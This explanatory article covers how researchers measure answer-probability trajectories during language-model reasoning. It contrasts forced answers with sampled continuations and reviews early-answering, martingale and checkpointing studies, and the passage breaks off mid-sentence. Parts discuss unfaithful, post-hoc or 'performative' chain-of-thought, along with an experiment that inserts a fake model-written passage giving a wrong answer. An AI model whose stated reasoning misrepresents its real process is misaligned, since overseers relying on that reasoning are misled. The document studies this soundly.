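# Interpreting token-probability trajectories of answer options during language model generation

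## What an answer-probability trajectory is

An answer-probability trajectory is a record of how a language model's probabilities for the possible answers to a question change as the model writes out its reasoning. Researchers interrupt the reasoning at several points, add a few words that prompt an answer, and measure the probability of each option. They then plot these probabilities against progress through the reasoning, with one curve for each option. They use the curves to argue about when the model arrived at its answer, whether the reasoning contributed to it, and how much of the reasoning the model could have skipped.

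### Tokens, probabilities and decoding

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. For example, after "so long and thanks for", a model might assign .44 to "all", .33 to "the", .15 to "your" and .08 to "that" (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026).

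The probabilities come from logits, which are raw scores, one per token, on no fixed scale. A function called softmax converts them by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total over the vocabulary:

p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and T is a setting called temperature. At T = 1, a token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Since the probabilities sum to one, one token's probability can rise only if the probability of at least one other token falls.

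A program writes text by picking one token from the distribution, adding it to the text and running the model again. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token every time. Sampled decoding draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Lower temperatures concentrate the distribution on the top token, and greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature approaches zero (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, 2026).

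A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. Developers now train many models, known as reasoning models, to write long chains of thought, usually between opening and closing markers. A prefix is the part of a chain of thought written up to a given point, and a checkpoint is a point at which researchers take a reading.

### Why a reading needs an answer position

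Suppose a model is reasoning about a question with four options, A to D. It computes a probability for the token "C" at every position, but at most positions this probability does not measure how likely the model is to choose option C, because an answer could not appear there. After "the reaction then releases", the token "C" is improbable whichever option the model would choose. After "the water reaches 40 degrees", it may be quite probable, as an abbreviation of Celsius. A plot of these values would mostly track grammar and subject matter.

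Answer probabilities therefore have to be read at a point where an answer would naturally come next. Jurafsky and Martin show that a little text is enough to create one. If the question "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?" is followed by "A:", the author's name becomes a likely continuation. If a prompt lists the choices (P) and (N) and ends with an open parenthesis, one of those two letters will very probably come next.

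Researchers do the same to a chain of thought by cutting it at a checkpoint and appending an answer suffix, such as the marker that closes the thinking followed by "The answer is". In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) let the model write its whole chain of thought, then cut that text at every tenth of its length. At each cut, they had the model generate one token and recorded the probability of each answer letter. These probabilities form a forced-answer distribution, which describes the answer the model would give if stopped at that point. This may differ from the answer it would reach if left to finish.

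Each reading is taken from a copy of the text with an answer suffix added, which the original chain of thought did not contain at that point. The procedure suits multiple-choice questions because each answer is a single letter and usually a single token. An answer such as "Charles Darwin" takes at least two tokens, so a complete reading must combine the probability of "Charles" with the probability of "Darwin" after it.

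### A running example

The following table uses invented numbers for one multiple-choice question. It shows the probability of each of the four answer letters at five checkpoints, from before the reasoning begins (0%) to its end (100%). The last column gives the total probability of all other tokens in the vocabulary.

| Share of reasoning written | A | B | C | D | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
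| 0% | .02 | .10 | .04 | .04 | .80 |
| 25% | .03 | .15 | .09 | .03 | .70 |
| 50% | .05 | .20 | .20 | .05 | .50 |
| 75% | .04 | .16 | .56 | .04 | .20 |
| 100% | .019 | .038 | .874 | .019 | .05 |

The curve for C rises throughout, slowly at first and then steeply, with its largest gain between 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning. The curve for B rises from .10 to .20 by the midpoint, where it meets C, and then falls. A and D stay at or below .05. The column for other tokens has the largest value in each of the first three rows, but it falls from .80 at the start to .05 at the end.

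The table does not establish that the model first favoured B, was undecided halfway, and then found the argument for C and became confident in it, though parts of that account may be right. The rise of B over the first half could mean that the early reasoning supported B, or only that any answer letter became a more likely next token, since A and C rose too. B's lead at the start is also hard to interpret because four fifths of the probability lies elsewhere. The tie at 50% might reflect a real balance between two answers, or the reasoning might have been cut off partway through an argument for C.

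The decoding rule affects how much of this information a study keeps. At 75%, greedy decoding would return C every time, while sampling would return C in about 56 of 100 draws, B in 16 and something other than a letter in 20. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, kept only the most probable option at each step of their multiple-choice questions, so their "answer trajectory" is a sequence of letters. In the example it would run B, B, a tie, C, C. This sequence shows the change of answer, but not that C had been gaining probability from the start.

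### The early-answering test

The practice goes back largely to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), who investigated in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents the process behind the answer. Reasoning can be unfaithful if it is post-hoc, or produced after the conclusion is already fixed. To test for this, the researchers cut the reasoning short and checked whether the answer changed. In their illustration, a model asked for the value of 5! answers 120 after its full chain of thought, but 50 when it has to answer after writing only "5! = 1x2x3x4x5".

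The main experiment used one model with 175 billion parameters, tuned on human feedback to act as an assistant, and eight multiple-choice tasks ranging from grade-school science to algebra. For each problem, the researchers sampled 100 chains of thought. They cut each chain before the first sentence and after every sentence, asked the model for the single most likely answer at each cut, and obtained the next-token probability of every choice. They then counted how often that answer matched the one given after the complete chain. The published curves show these rates of agreement across many samples, rather than the probabilities.

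Reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on the grade-school science sets ARC Easy and ARC Challenge and on OpenBookQA, another science set. It changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, where agreement with the final answer stayed low until the last two sentences of the chain. To compare tasks, Lanham and colleagues calculated the area over each agreement curve, which would be zero if cutting the chain short never changed the answer. The area was 0.44 for AQuA and 0.02 for ARC Easy.

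This measure had little to do with how much the reasoning helped, so reasoning can evidently change a model's answer without improving it. On LogiQA, a logic test, accuracy rose by only about one percentage point with a chain of thought, yet the task had the second-highest area, at 0.26. On HellaSwag, a text-completion task, accuracy fell by almost five points, but the area was still 0.12, the same as for the general-knowledge test MMLU, where reasoning helped.

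In a simpler comparison of answers with and without any reasoning, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one on seven of the eight tasks. Lanham and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models reason less faithfully on most of these tasks, and suggested that this may be because a more capable model can predict the answer confidently without the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), which applied their measure to three families of openly accessible models, proposes that larger models may hold in their weights the knowledge that the chain of thought would supply. An answer that stays the same when the reasoning is cut short may therefore show only that the question was easy for that model. Lanham and colleagues had no independent view of the model's internal process, and they treated early answering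 as a way to detect one kind of unfaithfulness, not as proof that reasoning is faithful when it passes the test.

### Longer reasoning, more readings

The chains of thought in that experiment averaged four sentences, enough for about five checkpoints. Reasoning models write far more. Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote an average of 760 more tokens of reasoning after its forced answer changed for the last time. Text that long has room for dozens of readings. Generating it also takes time and money, which is now a practical reason to ask which parts are necessary. Open models also make the readings straightforward, because anyone running one can edit its reasoning and inspect the full next-token distribution.

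Such readings have become common as a result, and they are no longer limited to multiple-choice tests. *Drop the Act* (2026) describes forcing an answer at every reasoning step in arithmetic problems and in programming tasks, where a verifier runs the forced code against test cases. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) applies the idea to forecasting. Most of this work uses the curves to support one or more of three claims.

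The **settling point** is the first checkpoint after which one answer stays above a chosen threshold. In the running example, it falls at 75% if the threshold is .5 and at 100% if it is .8. With a threshold of .9, the model never settles. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, instead looked for the sentence that brought the largest rise in the probability of the top answer. That sentence often came after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens for one of Google's Gemma models, and after 43–68% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They excluded every chain of thought where the model was already right without reasoning or where its confidence rose by less than .5, so these figures describe only cases with a substantial rise.

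If the forced answer is the same before and after the reasoning, the reasoning may not have affected it. On the forecasting questions, the immediate answer matched the model's most frequent answer after free reasoning 67% of the time. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for the large model DeepSeek-R1 on easy MMLU questions, where forced answers were accurate almost from the start. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy began near chance and improved gradually as the reasoning went on. The type of task can matter as much as its difficulty. After Datta and colleagues filtered out brief reversals, they found that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on about three in four numeric problems but on only about one in a hundred questions about which software tool to use. General claims about whether models "really" reason should probably be treated with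 suspicion unless they are about a specific task.

**Whether it could have stopped.** The reported token savings from stopping early are large. Boppana and colleagues cut up to 80% of the tokens on the MMLU questions and 30% on the harder science questions with similar accuracy, while Datta and colleagues saved about 500 tokens per question with a 2% loss in accuracy. Both teams used a hidden-state probe, a small classifier that works from the model's internal activations, to decide when to stop, because forcing an answer at every step adds computation. Reasoning to the end can also make an answer worse. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, Ballon and colleagues found that 7–11% of questions went from a correct answer before any reasoning to a wrong one at the end.

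In the running example, stopping at 75% would have returned C and saved a quarter of the text. The finished table shows this, but a program deciding at 75% would have only the first four rows, where the leading option has already changed once and could change again.

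## Deciding which probability to measure

At the 75% checkpoint of the running example, the probability of C was .56, which is the chance that the model answers C if it has to answer immediately. The chance that it would answer C after finishing its reasoning could be much higher or much lower. Researchers describe both numbers as the model's current answer, although the two can support opposite conclusions about the same reasoning. Anyone planning a trajectory study has to choose between them first, because they require different measurements.

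### Two distributions at one checkpoint

Let q be the question, c_1…c_k the first k tokens of the chain of thought, and s the answer suffix. The forced-answer distribution is:

F_k(a) = P(answer = a | q, c_1…c_k, s)

The suffix appears in the formula because it is part of the text the model continues. A different suffix gives a different distribution, even if the prefix is the same.

The continuation distribution has no suffix. The model carries on reasoning from the prefix, and the distribution covers the answers it might end with. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, define it as a sum over all possible further reasoning:

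G_k(a) = Σ_r P(r | q, c_1…c_k) × P(answer = a | q, c_1…c_k, r)

Here r is one possible completion of the model's reasoning. Each term is the probability of that completion times the probability of answer a after it.

Suppose that, at the 50% checkpoint of the running example, the model has a 70% chance of completing an argument for C, a 20% chance of returning to an argument for B, and a 10% chance of reaching no definite conclusion. It would then answer C with probability .95 after the argument for C, .05 after the argument for B, and .25 after the inconclusive reasoning. This gives G(C) = .7 × .95 + .2 × .05 + .1 × .25 = .70, so a study using continuations would report a clear lead for C. A study using forced answers would report a tie at the same checkpoint, because the forced-answer probabilities of B and C were both .20.

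Researchers estimate the continuation distribution by sampling because they can't add up every possible completion. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues drew 16 continuations from each checkpoint, with the same decoding settings as the original chain, and counted the answers. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) uses the same estimate to follow a model's uncertainty about its final answer. Forced answers take far less compute because they need only a few extra tokens. On the forecasting questions in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the reduction was 50- to 70-fold.

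The cheaper reading would be a good substitute if the two distributions were always close. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, compare them using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any answer or set of answers. For the correct answer a*, it follows that:

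|G_k(a*) − F_k(a*)| ≤ total variation distance between G_k and F_k

A measured difference in correctness therefore sets a minimum for how far the suffix has shifted the whole distribution. The shift can be large. When Wang and Zhu gave a model the first tenth of its reasoning about the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, all eight continuations reached the correct answer, −50, but the forced answer was 50.

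The bound works in only one direction because two distributions can give the correct answer the same probability and still differ on the other answers. The forecasting results show that two methods can have similar accuracy and still often give different answers. Free reasoning was only 1.9 percentage points more accurate than forced answering on questions like those used in training, and the gain was smaller on other questions. On questions from the first quarter of 2026, the forced answer differed from the most frequent free answer 44% of the time.

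### How the two become confused

The confusion often comes from the wording. Datta and colleagues describe a forced answer as the one the model "would predict after each step", which could refer to either distribution. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) groups early answering with methods that sample continuations, and describes them all as estimating "what a prefix leads to". That description fits sampled continuations, but a forced answer shows what the prefix leads to only if the model stops there.

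Boppana and colleagues trained probes on a model's hidden states to predict the answer it would eventually give, compared these predictions with forced answers, and treated both as evidence of the model's internal belief. Such a probe estimates the continuation distribution, so it has a different target from the forced answer. The two often agreed on easy questions, but a disagreement would not mean that either was faulty.

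*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar-looking distinction between whether a model can give the correct answer at a checkpoint and whether its answer stays correct at every later checkpoint. Both are properties of the forced-answer curve. Researchers can establish the second only after the chain has ended, and it describes only the chain that the model happened to write. The continuation distribution also covers the other chains that could have followed from the same prefix.

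### Why a forecast of the outcome has no predictable drift

In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) worked out how the two quantities are related when the question is whether an answer is correct. Their "commitment", F_t, is the probability that the forced answer at step t is correct, and their "verdict", G_t, is the probability that the model will end with a correct answer if it continues. Other researchers use "commitment" for the settling point, so readers need to check which meaning each paper uses.

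Suppose a model has a 50% chance of reaching the correct answer. Its next paragraph may contain a useful step, which would raise the chance to 80%, or a mistake, which would lower it to 20%. If these are equally likely, the average chance after the next paragraph is still 50%. If the average were 60%, the current chance would already be 60%, because it accounts for both possibilities.

A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. The proof that G_t is one takes a single line. Let Y be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let h_t be everything generated up to step t:

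E[G_{t+1} | h_t] = E[ E[Y | h_{t+1}] | h_t ] = E[Y | h_t] = G_t

The middle step uses the tower property of conditional expectation, by which averaging the better-informed forecasts gives back the less-informed one. This step requires the later history to include the earlier one. It does not require the model to be competent or to reason well, so the result holds whether the model improves its answers or makes them worse.

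The same proof works for a single option if Y is 1 when the final answer is C and 0 otherwise. The exact continuation curve for C can jump as the model writes, but its expected next change, given the text so far, is zero. If researchers sample many chains for one question and keep the finished ones in the average, the exact continuation curves must average to a flat line. A steady rise like C's in the running example would be surprising in such an average but is quite possible in a forced-answer curve.

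A series of probabilities from a language model can look like a forecast without being a martingale. The martingale guarantee covers exact forecasts of one fixed outcome under one fixed process, and a model's successive answers may not meet those conditions. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a test in which a model generates a sequence of answers, each conditioned on the earlier ones. The average distribution drifted during the first few answers, although starting the model with five independently drawn answer sequences greatly reduced the drift.

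### Why the forced answer can drift

Forced answers at successive checkpoints do not forecast one fixed outcome. Each reading concerns a different event, which is a correct answer if the model stops at that particular point. A model halfway through a long multiplication will rarely give the right product if it has to answer at once, but it will predictably do better after adding up the partial products. The forced-answer probability can therefore have a predictable drift:

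b_t = E[F_{t+1} − F_t | h_t]

The drift is positive when the next step is expected to improve the answer and negative when it is expected to make the answer worse. The rest of the actual change is a surprise that averages zero.

When the chain ends, the answer available at that moment is the final answer, so F and G both equal Y. The total change in the forced answer's correctness between step t and the end is therefore Y − F_t. Taking the expectation of this change, given the text so far, produces the identity that connects the two quantities:

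G_t − F_t = E[ b_t + b_{t+1} + … | h_t ]

The continuation probability (G) minus the forced-answer probability (F) equals the average change from further reasoning. If G is 10 points above F, further reasoning should add 10 points of accuracy, and if G is 10 points below F, stopping now would avoid a 10-point loss.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the result with two invented chains, each with a 50% chance of ending with a correct answer. At the checkpoint, the available answer is correct 75% of the time in chain A and 25% of the time in chain B.

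| Probability | Start | Checkpoint | End, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer is correct, chain A | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Forced answer is correct, chain B | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Chain will end correct, A or B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In Chain A, the model may already have the answer, and probably does, but tends to rework it and introduce mistakes, so stopping at the checkpoint gains 25 points. Chain B might be an unfinished calculation, so stopping there loses 25 points. The forecast of the final outcome is 50% throughout both chains, so even a perfect forecast would not distinguish them.

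This is a problem for methods that decide when to stop by predicting whether a chain will end with the correct answer. A low prediction may mean that the model is about to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one, or that it never had the correct answer. A flat prediction is also no evidence that the reasoning is failing to improve the answer, because an exact forecast would be flat on average even if the forced answer were improving rapidly.

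### What continuing did to 379 correct answers

The identity also suggests a direct experiment, in which researchers compare the forced answer at a prefix with fresh continuations from the same point. Zhou and colleagues ran this experiment with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on the mathematics problems in MATH-500. The model wrote one chain of up to 4,096 tokens per problem, and the researchers forced an answer every 512 tokens.

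They then selected every chain with a correct forced answer at or before 2,048 tokens and used the first checkpoint with a correct answer, which gave 379 points. They ignored how the chains had ended. Selecting only chains that ended wrong would have exaggerated the harm from continuing. From each point they sampled four new continuations, with the original temperature and the remaining token budget.

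The continuations ended with the correct answer 96.4% of the time. The forced answer was correct at every starting point, so continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the 379 starting points, all four continuations ended with the correct answer. At 13 starting points, at least two did not, including three starting points where none did.

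The losses were concentrated in a few problems, and for most problems the forced answer was a good guide to the final one. In 12 of the original chains, the model had gone on to a wrong answer. New continuations from those 12 points kept the correct answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% elsewhere, and accounted for nearly half of all the losses. In a separate run of eight new chains on each of 367 problems, ten problems accounted for 40% of the chains that went from an early correct answer to a wrong final one.

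Every starting answer was correct, so the design could detect only losses from continuing. The 3.6-point figure therefore does not measure how much the model gains when its forced answer is wrong. The researchers also took the single most probable forced answer, which can make an answer look more secure than it is. In an earlier study, they sampled 16 immediate answers at each of the same 12 points, and on average only 80% were correct.

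### A wrong answer inserted into the reasoning

The small model's forced answers and continuations mostly agreed without intervention once it had found a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues then tried to make them disagree. At 90 of the 379 points, they inserted a short passage, written as if by the model, that claimed to have found an error and gave a wrong answer as the correct one. The inserted answer was the model's most frequent wrong answer on that problem in 60 cases and the correct integer plus one in the other 30.

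| Text after the prefix | Forced answer correct | Continuations ending correct |
|---|---|---|
| Passage giving a wrong answer (90 points) | 32.2% | 93.6% |
| Passage expressing doubt only (96 points) | 91.7% | 95.8% |

The model gave the inserted wrong answer in 64.4% of cases when it had to answer immediately after the misleading passage, but in only 5.0% when it could continue before answering. Continuations from the same points without the passage ended with the correct answer in 94.4% of cases, and those with the passage were almost as accurate. Continuing after the passage raised accuracy by about 61 percentage points on average.

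The doubt-only control passage also claimed that the earlier work contained a mistake, but it gave no alternative answer, and forced answers remained correct in 91.7% of cases. The collapse therefore seems to have come mainly from naming a particular wrong answer just before asking for an answer. The model may simply have repeated the last answer mentioned in the text.

A forced-answer curve for one of these chains would usually show a sharp switch between answers, and a reader might conclude that the model had settled on a different answer. The continuation curve would barely move. A stopping rule based only on the forced answer could end the reasoning while that answer is temporarily wrong, while a forecast of the final answer would miss the disruption. The passage was artificial, and a model might be less likely to recover from a wrong answer that it reached through its own reasoning.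 But models often mention a candidate answer to check it, and a checkpoint placed just after such a mention could produce a similar false switch.

### Conditions behind the result

The martingale result and the gap identity are exact, but they assume a fixed way of continuing. The definition of G includes the temperature, the token limit and the treatment of unfinished chains. In the earlier study, the researchers allowed each continuation from the 12 difficult points 4,096 extra tokens and counted it as wrong if it produced no answer. 16% succeeded, largely because 76% ran out of tokens before answering. When the researchers used the original token budget and forced an answer at the end if necessary, 50% succeeded. The model's chance of ending correct is undefined until someone specifies how it will continue, so neither figure is its true chance.

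F depends just as much on the stopping procedure. When the researchers closed the reasoning at 160 truncated prefixes without adding the words that prompt an answer, 69% produced no answer. The identity also holds only if both procedures give the same answer at the end of the chain. If, after the completed reasoning, the model gives a different answer with the suffix than it would have given without it, the gap includes that mismatch.

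**Each forecast must use the whole history.** Suppose a signal predicts a coin toss correctly 80% of the time. An observer who sees the signal indicate heads should forecast an 80% chance of heads. If the observer then forgets the signal, the forecast should fall to 50%. Both forecasts are well calibrated, but anyone who remembers the signal could predict the 30-point fall. A hidden-state probe that uses only the current activations might lose information in the same way.

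Zhou and colleagues looked for such predictable movement in real probes, with inconclusive results. They trained one probe to predict whether the forced answer was correct and another to predict whether the final answer would be. They then trained another network to predict each probe's next change. An exact forecast of the final outcome would score zero on their measure. The probe for the final answer scored .249 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and .244 on a 7-billion-parameter one. The probe for the forced answer had similar scores of .284 and .221. They could not tell whether the cause was lost history or ordinary error in the probes. The theorem applies to the exact continuation probability, but not necessarily to a trained probe.

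**Checkpoints must not depend on the future.** A checkpoint after 1,024 tokens meets this condition, but one at 90% of a finished chain does not, because its position is unknown until the chain ends. Wang and Zhu placed their checkpoints by percentage and found that, for one model on MATH-500, the success rate of continuations fell from 81% at the halfway point to 68% at the 90% point. They suggest that later reasoning disturbed answers that the model could already reach. That may be right, but exact continuation probabilities at fixed token positions could not fall like this on average, so the placement may have contributed. The fall could also occur if the researchers generated the continuations differently from the original chains.

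The experiments at the 379 points and with the inserted passage used one small model and one set of mathematics problems. The gap could be much larger or smaller for other models or tasks, but the identity does not depend on either.

### Matching the probability to the claim

The forced-answer distribution supports claims about the answer a model would give immediately, such as "If stopped at 75%, the model would most likely have answered C" in the running example. The continuation distribution supports claims about the answer the model is likely to reach if it keeps reasoning, such as "By 75%, the model was very likely to end at C". A claim that the remaining quarter of the reasoning was useful or harmful requires both distributions, measured from the same prefix, because it is about the difference between them.

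Neither measurement establishes what the model believes. *Drop the Act* marks the first step at which a forced answer is correct and classifies every later step as "performative" because the correct answer was already available. The results from the 379 points lend this some support, since most continuations kept the answer. But a correct forced answer does not show that the model had finished working on the problem or that the later steps misrepresented what it was doing. Those steps might have been genuine checks, and in the inserted-answer experiment, continuing restored the correct answer.

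A successful continuation also doesn't show that the model already had the answer at the checkpoint. Wang and Zhu write that a model "knows" the answer before it can say it, but they also describe their measure as behavioural, not as a claim about internal states. On 70% of the MATH-500 problems, at least three quarters of one model's continuations from the first tenth of its reasoning reached the correct answer. That model solved 82% of the problems with a full chain of thought, so many of the continuations may have succeeded because it worked out the answer after the checkpoint.

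One of their robustness checks has the same ambiguity. Replacing 30% of the prefix's tokens with random ones reduced the success of continuations by only 2.8 points at the first checkpoint. Wang and Zhu took this as confirmation that the answer was deeply embedded in the model's state, but the drop would also be small if the model barely needed the prefix. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* argues that such measurements do not establish how much a prefix helps compared with having none. Also sampling continuations from the bare question would help distinguish an answer already present in the prefix from one the model could have found anyway.

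## Taking the readings

When researchers force an answer by cutting the chain of thought short and adding a suffix, the reading depends mainly on where they cut and which suffix they add. If they estimate from sampled continuations instead, the number of samples they draw matters most.

### The forced-answer procedure in order

Ballon and colleagues published their prompts and settings, which makes their study a useful worked example. They tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B from Alibaba, and gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects with ten options each. The procedure has five steps.

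1. Generate one complete chain of thought and store it. The researchers told each model to reply with a single letter, switched on its thinking mode and saved the reasoning. They used the recommended sampling settings, with a temperature of .6 for Qwen3 and 1 for gpt-oss.
2. Cut the stored chain at the checkpoints. Nine cuts, one at every tenth of the reasoning tokens, plus the empty and the full chain gave eleven checkpoints.
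3. Put the question before the prefix and an answer suffix after it. For Qwen3, the suffix was a sentence written as if by the model, saying that time was short and that it had to answer now, followed by the marker that ends the thinking. For gpt-oss it had no words, only markers that close the reasoning and open the final answer.
4. Read one next-token distribution. The researchers took the probabilities directly from the logits, without the temperature they had used to generate the chain. At a temperature of .6, C would be about 8 times as probable as B at the 75% checkpoint of the running example, instead of 3.5 times.
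5. Record the probability of every option and the total for all other tokens.

The last step is easy to skip, but the information lost by skipping it can't be recovered later. *STEP* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied softmax only to the logits of the candidate answers, which gives each option's share of their combined probability but discards the probability on other tokens. In the running example, the first row would become A .10, B .50, C .20 and D .20, and a reader couldn't tell that four fifths of the probability had been on other tokens. Anyone who keeps the full record can still calculate the shares.

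Anyone taking readings also needs to check which tokens count as an option. Ballon and colleagues counted only bare capital letters, because letters with a leading space rarely ranked first after the suffixes they used. But after a suffix such as "The answer is", the letter would normally follow a space, and many models have a separate token for the space and letter together.

Step 4 involves no sampling, so repeating it on the same text gives the same probabilities, apart from small numerical differences. The randomness comes from step 1, where the model could have written a different chain. Ballon and colleagues therefore ran the whole procedure three times, with new chains each time. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 30.8–42.3% without reasoning to 49.0–73.1% with the full chain.

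| Model | GPQA Diamond, no reasoning | GPQA Diamond, full chain | MMLU-Pro, no reasoning | MMLU-Pro, full chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.8% | 54.4% | 40.4% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.8% | 49.0% | 43.1% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.4% | 62.5% | 50.4% | 76.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.6% | 65.7% | 42.5% | 74.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42.3% | 73.1% | 46.4% | 79.4% |

Before they had written anything, the models already did better than chance, which is 25% on GPQA Diamond and 10% on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy rose fastest over the last 40% of the reasoning, except in Qwen3-8B, where it fell at the final checkpoint because of a formatting habit. Random text of the same length produced almost none of the improvement.

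The standard deviation across the three runs was between 0.3 and 2.9 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and at most 0.2 on MMLU-Pro. This measures how much the results vary when a model answers the same questions again, but not how much they depend on which questions are on the test. Because GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, the choice of questions adds a standard error of about three percentage points to an accuracy of 73%.

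### Choosing the checkpoints

Percentages make it easy to average across chains of different lengths, but the same percentage can cover very different amounts of text. Qwen3-4B wrote 7,639 tokens about the first GPQA Diamond question, so each tenth contained about 764 tokens. Percentage cuts also ignore sentence boundaries. In gpt-oss-20b's chain for the same question, the 10% cut fell inside the number 5.5, and the model had to answer after the text "density approx 5".

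Datta and colleagues cut the reasoning chain at the ends of sentences. Yu and colleagues asked their models to write each reasoning step on a separate line and took a reading after every line. Both methods keep statements whole, but a long chain may need hundreds of readings, and the checkpoints in different chains don't line up.

Zhou and colleagues took a reading every 512 tokens on a separate branch, so the original chain continued without the suffix. Readings taken during generation must be separated this way, because a suffix left in the chain would affect all the reasoning after it. Taking each reading at the first sentence end after every 512 tokens would both keep statements whole and avoid the need to know how long the chain will be.

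The spacing also limits what a study can detect. Zhou and colleagues counted the chains that had a correct forced answer within the first 2,048 tokens but ended with a wrong one. Among 240 chains from their 1.5-billion-parameter model, they found five such chains when they took readings every 1,024 or every 512 tokens, and seven when they took them every 256. For a 7-billion-parameter model on 262 problems, halving the spacing from 1,024 to 512 tokens raised the count from three to nine.

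Adding checkpoints between the existing ones can reveal more of these cases but cannot remove any. The same is true of answer switches, since a model can change its answer and change it back between two readings. A count of switches therefore means little unless the checkpoint spacing is also reported, and counts from studies with different spacing are not comparable.

### Answers longer than one token

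The complete way to score an answer of several tokens is to multiply the probabilities of all its tokens. If a model gives "Charles" a probability of .6 and then gives "Darwin" .9, the probability of "Charles Darwin" is .6 × .9 = .54. This takes a separate calculation for each candidate answer. It also tends to favour short answers, because each additional token multiplies the result by a number no greater than one.

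In one of their secondary measures, Wang and Zhu averaged the logarithms of the token probabilities, which reduces the effect of answer length. For "Charles Darwin", this amounts to taking the square root of .54, or about .73. The resulting values do not generally sum to one across all possible answers, so they aren't a probability distribution.

Reading only the first token of each answer takes less compute, and Yu and colleagues recommend it for fixed lists of answers. This method can separate "Darwin" from "Mendel", but not "Charles Darwin" from "Charles Lyell". It may also count an unlisted answer's probability toward a listed one, since "Charles" could begin "Charles Lyell" even when only "Charles Darwin" is on the list.

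Datta and colleagues recorded only the most probable token on their numeric problems, where most answers were a single token. If a model splits numbers into digits, this method would miss a change from 12 to 17 because both start with 1.

Researchers can also let the model write its forced answer in full. Zhou and colleagues allowed up to 48 tokens, and Wang and Zhu allowed up to 64. Both teams used software that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions. For search queries, Datta and colleagues converted each query into a vector representing its meaning and treated two queries as the same answer if the vectors' cosine similarity was at least .9.

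Written answers give only one answer per checkpoint, with no probabilities for the alternatives. The results also depend on the program that extracts and compares the answers. Wang and Zhu found a bug in how their program removed closing brackets, and fixing it changed the results of 90 evaluations.

If the model samples its written answer, some switches may be due to chance alone. Zhou and colleagues found that sampled and greedy forced answers differed in accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 1.8). But gains and losses can cancel out in an average, so greedy decoding is safer for counting switches.

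### How much the suffix matters

The evidence on suffixes seems contradictory. Ballon and colleagues repeated their Qwen3 measurements without the sentence about limited time, leaving only the end-of-thinking marker. The curves showed the same general patterns. They did not run this check on the gpt-oss models.

Zhou and colleagues also concluded that the choice of suffix made little difference. When they closed the reasoning at 160 truncated prefixes without prompting for an answer, only about 49 produced one. Those answers agreed with the forced ones on correctness in 85.7% of cases. The model was probably closer to an answer at those points, so agreement could be much lower elsewhere.

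Wang and Zhu tried five suffixes with three models, using 100 MATH-500 problems and prefixes containing the first tenth of the reasoning. They report gaps of 39 to 94 percentage points between forced answers and free continuations. These gaps don't measure the effect of changing the suffix, which is the difference between the first five rows of this table of the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Qwen3-32B, thinking on | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | gpt-oss-120b |
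|---|---|---|---|
| Original suffix, with box | 35% | 27% | 26% |
| More natural wording, with box | 41% | 28% | 23% |
| "Answer is", with box | 35% | 29% | 18% |
| "Final answer:" | 17% | 16% | 11% |
| Request for a bare number | 5% | 22% | 0% |
| Free continuation | 80% | 78% | 94% |

Changing the suffix moved forced-answer accuracy by as much as 36 points for Qwen3-32B, 13 for Qwen3-8B and 26 for gpt-oss-120b. Most of the change came from removing the box, a formatting command that often surrounds the final answer in written mathematics. Accuracy differed by at most 6, 2 and 8 points, respectively, among the three suffixes with a box. Even the best combination of model and suffix was 39 points less accurate than free continuation, so poor wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

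Wang and Zhu also ranked the suffixes by how far each departed from the text a model would normally see, and this ranking exactly matched the ranking by average gap size. The match is weak evidence for their theory because the first ranking was their own judgement and covered only five suffixes.

Several differences in design could explain why the three studies reached such different conclusions:

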